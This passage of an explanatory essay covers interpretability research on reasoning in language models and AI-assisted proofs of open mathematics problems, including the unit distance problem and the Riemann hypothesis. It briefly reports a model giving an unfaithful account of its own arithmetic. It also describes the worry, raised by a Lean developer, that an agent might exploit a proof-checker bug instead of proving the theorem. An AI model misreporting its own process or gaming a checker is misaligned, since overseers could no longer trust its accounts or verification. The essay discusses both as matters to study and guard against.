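A small network trained on far more varied data did much better. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated word problems about quantities that depend on each other, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school. They trained a network with about 100 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2. To keep the arithmetic easy, they used only the numbers from 0 to 22 and wrapped around to 0 after 22, so 17 + 13 was 7.

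A solution template is the pattern of steps left after removing all names and numbers. Problems with 21 operations had at least 90 trillion templates, far too many for the network to memorise. The researchers also made sure that no template appeared in both the training and the test data. After training on problems with up to 21 operations, the network solved 99.5% of new problems with 21 operations, 96.0% of those with 28 and 84.3% of those with 32.

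The network solved most problems that were 50% longer than any it had trained on, which is very different from the collapse on the letter puzzles. But its method became less reliable. If all the errors had been independent slips, accuracy at 32 operations would still have been about 99%.

The solutions also contained almost no unnecessary steps. Suppose a problem states that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the task is to find Y. A solver that calculated everything it could would also calculate E, but the network rarely included such steps. It must have identified which quantities were needed before writing them.

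To find out when this happened, Ye and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal values. Here, the fact was whether the answer depends on a given quantity. At the end of the question, before the network had written any of its solution, the probe was right 99.6% of the time for problems with 21 operations and 95.5% for those with 32. The network had therefore already computed which quantities the answer depended on, though not necessarily their values.

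Another probe showed that the network represented which quantities depended on which even before it reached the question. This included quantities not needed to answer the question, which the training solutions never mentioned. Ye and colleagues consider this a skill beyond what the training data required.

The network's mistakes suggest that it used the information the probe detected. When it calculated an unnecessary quantity in the harder set of problems, the probe had marked that quantity as necessary about four times out of five. This is only a correlation, and a probe can detect information that a network never uses, so altering the internal values would be a stronger test.

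Depth mattered more than size. A network with 20 narrow layers solved 87.4% of the problems with 32 operations, while one with four wide layers and about twice as many weights solved 27.3%. Later layers were better at recognising needed quantities that were several dependencies away from the question. This suggests that the network traced the dependencies back layer by layer, and that a shallow network had too few layers to finish.

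Ye and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4, and they trained their network on only one type of problem in one format. It differs from the letter-puzzle networks in several ways, so we can't be sure why it generalised so much better. The most likely reason is the variety of its training data. Goddard and colleagues also found that transformers generalised to new linear rules only if the training rules were varied enough, and the letter-puzzle networks did better on new lengths when their training text varied in length.

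### What the training solutions spell out

The format of the training solutions also affects accuracy. In the equation-solving experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, the model trained to write the current equation after every operation solved 97.3% of the problems. The model trained to list only the operations solved 58.7%, hardly more than the 56.4% solved by a model that wrote no steps.

The researchers then inserted an equation from a different problem into the written steps. Versions that wrote the equation often simplified the inserted one correctly, so they were working from the latest line rather than the original question. Without the insertion, the version that wrote no equations reached 16.6% of its right answers through wrong steps, compared with none for the version that wrote every equation.

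Longer solutions alone don't explain the benefit. In another task, the model read stories in which people moved objects while others were out of the room, then predicted where someone would look for an object. Accuracy was 86.6% when the model restated each event and then listed where everything was and what everyone believed, but 43.8% when it restated each event and described only what had changed. The solutions that described only changes were still about three-quarters as long as the others.

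One experiment supports the view that networks learn the patterns visible in their training text rather than the rules that produced it. Nadgir and colleagues generated sequences from a limited set of allowed transitions between symbols, then disguised the symbols with a code that changed at regular intervals. This created many more visible transitions without changing the underlying rules. The number of training examples the networks needed rose roughly in line with the number of visible transitions. A network that had discovered the underlying rules would have needed no more examples than before.

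One test of whether larger models' solutions have this step-by-step structure let Qwen3-14B see only the question and the most recent part of its own solution. The model kept 75% of its usual accuracy when it could see the last 70 tokens on GSM8K, where correct solutions ran to about 1,000 tokens, and the last 400 on MATH-500, where they ran to about 4,000. When it instead saw the same number of earlier tokens picked at random, it kept 0% on GSM8K and 2% on MATH-500. The model can therefore produce most of these solutions from the question and its most recent text, as the step-by-step account predicts. It may still use earlier parts of its solution when it can see them.

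### Finding a circuit for subtraction

These experiments show what a network can learn from particular data. To find out how a model trained on ordinary text reaches an answer, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this for simple sums in four models, including Llama 3 8B.

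Suppose the model is completing "226 − 68 =", for which the answer is 158. The researchers first run it on another sum, "21 + 17 =", and record its internal values. They then run it on the subtraction again, but replace the values of one component with those recorded from the addition. If 158 becomes less likely and 38 becomes more likely, the component matters. Let *P* be the probability of an answer before the swap and *P*\* its probability afterwards. The size of the effect is

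½ × [(*P*\*(38) − *P*(38)) / *P*(38) + (*P*(158) − *P*\*(158)) / *P*\*(158)].

For example, if the swap raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and lowers that of 158 from 90% to 60%, the effect is (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25. A component that plays no part scores 0.

This shows which components matter, but not whether they are enough on their own. To test that, Nikankin and colleagues kept the circuit intact and replaced the values everywhere else in the model with their averages over many arithmetic problems. The circuit alone accounted for 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance, by a measure based on the model's score for the correct answer.

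In this circuit, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. Neurons in the middle and later layers then make the right answer more likely. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the model to do well.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Several such neurons could together pick out one answer. If a second neuron raised the probability of results between 140 and 160, and a third did the same for results ending in 8, only 158 would fit all three patterns, although none of the neurons calculates it.

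The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to patterns like these. When they switched off the neurons behind one pattern, accuracy fell on the sums that fit that pattern. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". It already produced most of the right answers early in training, so it doesn't seem to replace an earlier method.

This is evidence that the model neither memorises sums nor adds column by column. The rules generalise, because a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 covers many sums that the model may never have seen. But each rule is tied to a range of numbers, so a rule about results near 160 doesn't help with an eight-digit sum. GPT-3's accuracy falls steeply on longer numbers, which would fit such a mechanism, though nobody has traced the circuit in GPT-3.

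The study's scope is narrow. Llama 3 8B reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, and the study used only sums within that limit that the model got right. The circuit therefore explains the model's correct answers better than its mistakes. When a model writes out a long sum column by column, it may use these rules for each small step and still follow a general procedure from one step to the next.

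### Two paths to 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar combination of partial rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the network. Its units, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. The researchers traced how the features influenced each other on a single prompt, then tested the explanation by changing the matching values in the original model.

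For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One combines the approximate sizes of the numbers and estimates a total near 92. The other responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. This is the estimate-and-last-digit method from the 248 + 376 example, found here in a model that people used.

The features in the last-digit path also became active in quite different text, such as a list of academic references in which the model had to predict a journal's year from its volume number. The model had learned something about numbers ending in 6 and 9 that it reused without being asked to add, so the path isn't just a memory of this sum.

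When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is the method taught in school, but it doesn't match what they found inside the network. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and separately learned to add by predicting answers. This is a particularly clear case of an unfaithful explanation, because the researchers could compare the explanation with the computation.

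### From Dallas to Austin

Sums show how a model combines partial rules, but not whether it can use an intermediate result without writing it down. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A model could work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it could go straight from Dallas to Austin because the two cities often appear in the same texts.

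Researchers studied how a large model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas that became active after "Dallas" and contributed to the answer "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence of multi-step inference, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" but the answer changed to match the new state. A model that relied only on a link between Dallas and Austin would have kept its answer.

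The tracing also revealed a direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas, so the network was using an association and an inference at once. The swap shows that the inference was strong enough to determine the answer.

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning inside language models, describes similar findings for other two-step questions. Biran and colleagues found that early layers identify the intermediate fact and later layers use it. Many errors occurred because the model identified this fact too late, with few layers left to use it. The researchers corrected some of these errors by copying a later layer's output back to an earlier layer and rerunning the rest of the network.

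The survey cites work by Yang and colleagues in which Llama 2 models reliably recalled the intermediate fact but often failed to apply it to the rest of the question. In the Dallas example, such a model would represent Texas internally but still not reach Austin.

Other models skip the intermediate fact. Ju and colleagues studied this by editing a stored fact in a model and checking whether answers that depended on it changed. If an edit moved Dallas to Georgia, a model that reasoned through the state should name Atlanta as the capital of the state containing Dallas, while one that linked Dallas directly to the answer would still name Austin. They traced many of these failures to update to "shortcut neurons", which connect the start of the question directly to its answer.

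Another study by Yang and colleagues found that models formed an internal representation of the intermediate fact when they reasoned through it, but not on questions that invited a shortcut. Without the shortcuts, performance fell to a little over a third of its previous level. Pan and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent reasoning ability is illusory. That fairly describes the lost performance, but the rest is harder to explain unless the models made some use of the intermediate fact.

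Models also use shortcuts in arithmetic. Lin and colleagues found that models which solved chains of calculations without writing steps often treated operations as if their order didn't matter. This worked on problems in a fixed format but failed when the researchers shuffled the statements. The letter-puzzle networks similarly got right answers when they shifted and rotated in the wrong order, because the order didn't affect the result.

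According to the survey, whether a network learns to infer or learns a shortcut depends on its training. Wang and colleagues trained transformers on single facts and on conclusions that combine them. The networks first memorised the training examples and only much later began to infer new conclusions. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". It came sooner when the training data contained more conclusions for each single fact.

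Ordinary text may contain too few such combinations. Abramov and colleagues found that adding artificially generated ones could bring about the change. Yao and colleagues found that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps the network must do internally, although training on easier cases first considerably reduces the amount needed. This is a good reason to have models write their steps down, since each written step requires only a short inference inside the network.

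### Who chases whom

These methods all require the network to keep track of which piece of information goes where. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, just as 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 contain the same numbers. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. If it only added up a sentence's word vectors, it would get the same total for both sentences and couldn't tell them apart.

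McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this problem by combining each word with its role. In a simple version, "cats" is 2, "dogs" is 5, the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Multiplying each word by its role and adding the results gives (2, 5) for "cats chase dogs" and (5, 2) for "dogs chase cats". The general formula is

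*W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*,

where *f*ᵢ is the vector for an item, *r*ᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. *W* and *b* stretch, rotate and move the result, which is why the structure isn't obvious when people look at the numbers in a real network.

The researchers fitted this formula to a network's internal vectors, then replaced those vectors with the formula's output and let the network continue. In small networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters, the answers stayed correct at least 99.98% of the time when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. When all letters had the same role, so the formula recorded which letters were present but not their order, the answers were mostly wrong. This is what we would expect if the networks' success depended on the structure.

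McCoy and colleagues also found that the formula closely approximated the representations of seven large open models. They studied one of these, GPT-OSS-20b, in detail on arithmetic, logic, code and language. They could change a model's behaviour by editing the structure in its representations. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for pairs of word and role that they had left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as the subject. The networks must therefore combine words and roles systematically, instead of storing each pair separately.

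Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reported that McCoy, a linguist at Yale, compares symbolic structure in language models to a pointillist painting, in which the dots form a picture only from further away. The comparison suits the internal vectors, but the headline goes beyond the evidence, because the formula describes how a network stores information, and McCoy and colleagues say they aren't explaining how the network produces that information. A model could store 226 and 68 in the right roles and still subtract them with a bag of heuristics.

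The researchers also had to choose the possible roles in advance. A good fit shows that the formula captures the information the network needs, but the network could be using a simpler set of roles. The study is good evidence that neural networks can represent symbolic structure, but much weaker evidence about whether they reason by manipulating it.

### How much of a model these studies explain

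Nobody has traced more than a small part of what a large model does. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are among the successes. Their substitute network also did not perfectly reproduce the original model, and the method didn't explain why attention heads attended to particular tokens. The sums and two-step questions were short, and the researchers chose them partly because they could guess what an intermediate result would look like.

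Most of the models are also old. Nikankin and colleagues studied models released between 2021 and 2024, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024. McCoy and colleagues included newer open models, but outside researchers can't examine the internal values of leading commercial systems because the companies don't publish the weights. None of these studies traced a flagship model from late 2026.

These circuits explain how a network produces a single token or a very short answer, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, each of which can depend on results from much earlier in the text. To explain a long solution, researchers would have to trace those results through the text as well as the network.

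## Solutions to open mathematical problems

Mathematicians can check a model's solution to an open problem, even though nobody can yet trace a solution of several thousand tokens through the network that produced it. Open problems are a distinctive test because the training data contains no finished solution to memorise. Since one bad step invalidates a proof, a model also can't succeed just by guessing the conclusion.

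Even when a problem is open, the training data may contain every technique that its proof needs, as well as proofs of similar theorems. Proofs of open problems are also harder to mark. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten research-level problems, some of which had been open for years before their authors solved them, and notes that a proof's correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

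People, models and checking software contributed differently to the main results of 2026. Lean, which appears in the table, is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

| Result | What people did | What the model did | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem (May) | Ran the model on a collection of open problems | Found the proof | Outside mathematicians |
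| 722 manuscripts (October) | Gave the model about 4,000 problems | Found the results, mostly from a single prompt | Lean for some of them |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Levent Alpöge guided the approach | Developed much of the argument and helped to write it in Lean | Several independent proof checkers |

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2*n*. A rescaled grid does better, with about

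*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, the proof constructs arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014.

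The model needed a general argument, because it could not have found this result by trying arrangements and counting pairs. The conjecture is about how the number of pairs grows as *n* increases without limit, so no single arrangement can refute it. With δ at 0.014, the guaranteed number of pairs exceeds the plain grid's 2*n* only beyond about 3 × 10²¹ points.

Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create more unit distances. To show that suitable systems exist, it used methods well known to algebraic number theorists, who were surprised that these methods were relevant to this geometric question.

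Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so the model's training text would have favoured the wrong conclusion. The cipher experiments showed that GPT-4 tended to give probable answers even when they were wrong, but that tendency would not have led to this proof.

The proof is much weaker evidence that the model can invent new methods. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman thought AI had an advantage because it can pursue difficult approaches for longer than people without getting overwhelmed. Combining known methods can still require multi-step inference, since each method has to produce what the next one needs.

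### About 4,000 problems

A list of successes is weak evidence of reliability if nobody knows how many attempts failed. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of its next major model. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group counts as one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the 4,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Free Press Journal's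 *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that most results took, on average, as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

A model with a poor grasp of mathematics is unlikely to have produced these results by luck, even with 4,000 chances. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would complete about 0.003% of such proofs, or an average of about 0.1 correct proofs from 4,000 problems. To succeed on 9% of the problems, it would need to get 97.7% of the steps right, or about 97% if half of the October results turned out to be wrong. These figures are only illustrative, because real proofs vary in length and a model can revise its steps, but they show that selecting the successes can't make up for unreliable steps.

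The 9% figure includes partial progress and applies only to the problems that OpenAI chose. If the company favoured problems that looked suitable for AI, the success rate on other open problems could be much lower.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The three are 0.4% of the total, but this counts only errors that people found and OpenAI acted on within a day, so the true error rate could be much higher. The manuscripts are also not 722 independent successes, since one mistake can invalidate several.

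The manuscripts were at different stages of checking. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", meaning those that nobody had yet written in Lean. Lean would not have accepted a proof that depended on the wrong sign. But the error doesn't show that the model was matching patterns, because people who understand an argument also make sign errors.

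### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a simple, known set. The positions of these points determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude.

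*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work at length. The account credits both him and Claude with a substantial part. Alpöge had been combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the hypothesis, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof derives from the mathematician Stepanov's argument for a related theorem. That argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a zero is repeated, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of √*X* links for a sum of length *X*, or 1,000 links for a sum of length one million.

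Alpöge's timeline runs from one of OpenAI's results of 6 October to a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis on 16 November, so this was very different from sending a single prompt. Earlier, Anthropic had reported an attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a related result. The later success may be partly due to Alpöge's guidance, OpenAI's result or a better model, but we can't tell which by comparing the two attempts.

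The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read within a day. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day after establishing four things:

1. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined, is correct.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
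3. The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof.

The third check matters because a flawless proof of a slightly different statement would be worthless here. The fourth addresses the worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug in the checker instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, a Lean developer, describes this worry in *Riemann con leche* (2026), but had not seen an agent attempt it unless asked to. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

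These checks leave no reasonable doubt that the proof is correct, but it is too early to say how new its ideas are. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can apply elsewhere.

Recall of a stored proof does not plausibly explain this result. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI and shown it to colleagues months earlier. But Mowshowitz writes that the draft took a different approach and that Masullo himself said it was far from ready.

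### Reasoning, or plausible steps that pass a check

OpenAI's account of the unit distance proof supports part of Bubeck's view that the model reasoned its way to the result unaided. OpenAI used a general-purpose model with no added software to search through proof strategies, and people checked the proof only after it was finished. But according to Quanta Magazine, the abridged chain of thought is a "rewritten summary" that two human experts produced with another OpenAI model, so it can't show whether the original steps were sound or whether the answer depended on them.

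Subbarao Kambhampati attributes such successes to how developers train the models. A program runs or fails, and a proof is correct or incorrect, so training can reward success in coding and mathematics precisely. In his view, a model can learn from enough examples what the steps look like and, without learning a general reasoning process, put together a plausible result that people or software then verify.

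This could explain why models have improved so much in these two fields, but checking a proof afterwards can only reject a bad one, not correct it. If the model only assembles plausible steps, the steps it treats as plausible must be valid often enough for a long argument to be correct. The finished proofs alone are not enough to tell whether a model is doing this or reasoning.

Kambhampati also argues that describing a solution step by step is much harder for a language model than guessing it. This is a good point about sums, where the answer is a single number, but it applies less well to open problems, where the solution is a proof and therefore consists of steps.

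If the October model relied on plausibility and left the judging to others, many of its failures should be fluent but false proofs presented as finished. If it followed the logic, it should more often have identified the missing step and reported that it was stuck. Counting both kinds of failure across all 4,000 problems would provide better evidence than another list of successes.

Researchers could also change the rules, as they did with base-nine addition, by taking a theorem that a model has proved, altering one assumption so that a standard technique no longer works, and asking for a new proof. If Kambhampati is right, the model would often use the technique anyway, while a model that reasons should avoid it. Planting a false intermediate result in the raw chain of thought would test whether the proof depends on the written steps, but only the companies could do this with their leading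 models.

Poor results in fields without clear right answers would be harder to interpret. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding. We would expect this if Kambhampati's account is right, but also if models can reason but know too little about weddings.

### The best result and the usual one

A theorem needs only one correct proof, so failed attempts matter little if someone can recognise the correct one. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* accordingly describes results such as the unit distance proof as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Tests of dependability, such as Humanity's First Exam, instead require a model to be right every time.

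Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. In 50 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

Now suppose that the same model answers each easy question correctly 97% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 50 of them right in a row is

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

The model would almost certainly prove the theorem and would probably get at least one easy question wrong, even though it is far more reliable on the easy questions.

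How hard a task is for people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for models. The unit distance proof required knowledge of two distant branches of mathematics. Few people know both, but this is less of an obstacle for a model trained on the literature of both. Most errors on Humanity's First Exam came from misreading pictures, and the proof did not require interpreting any.
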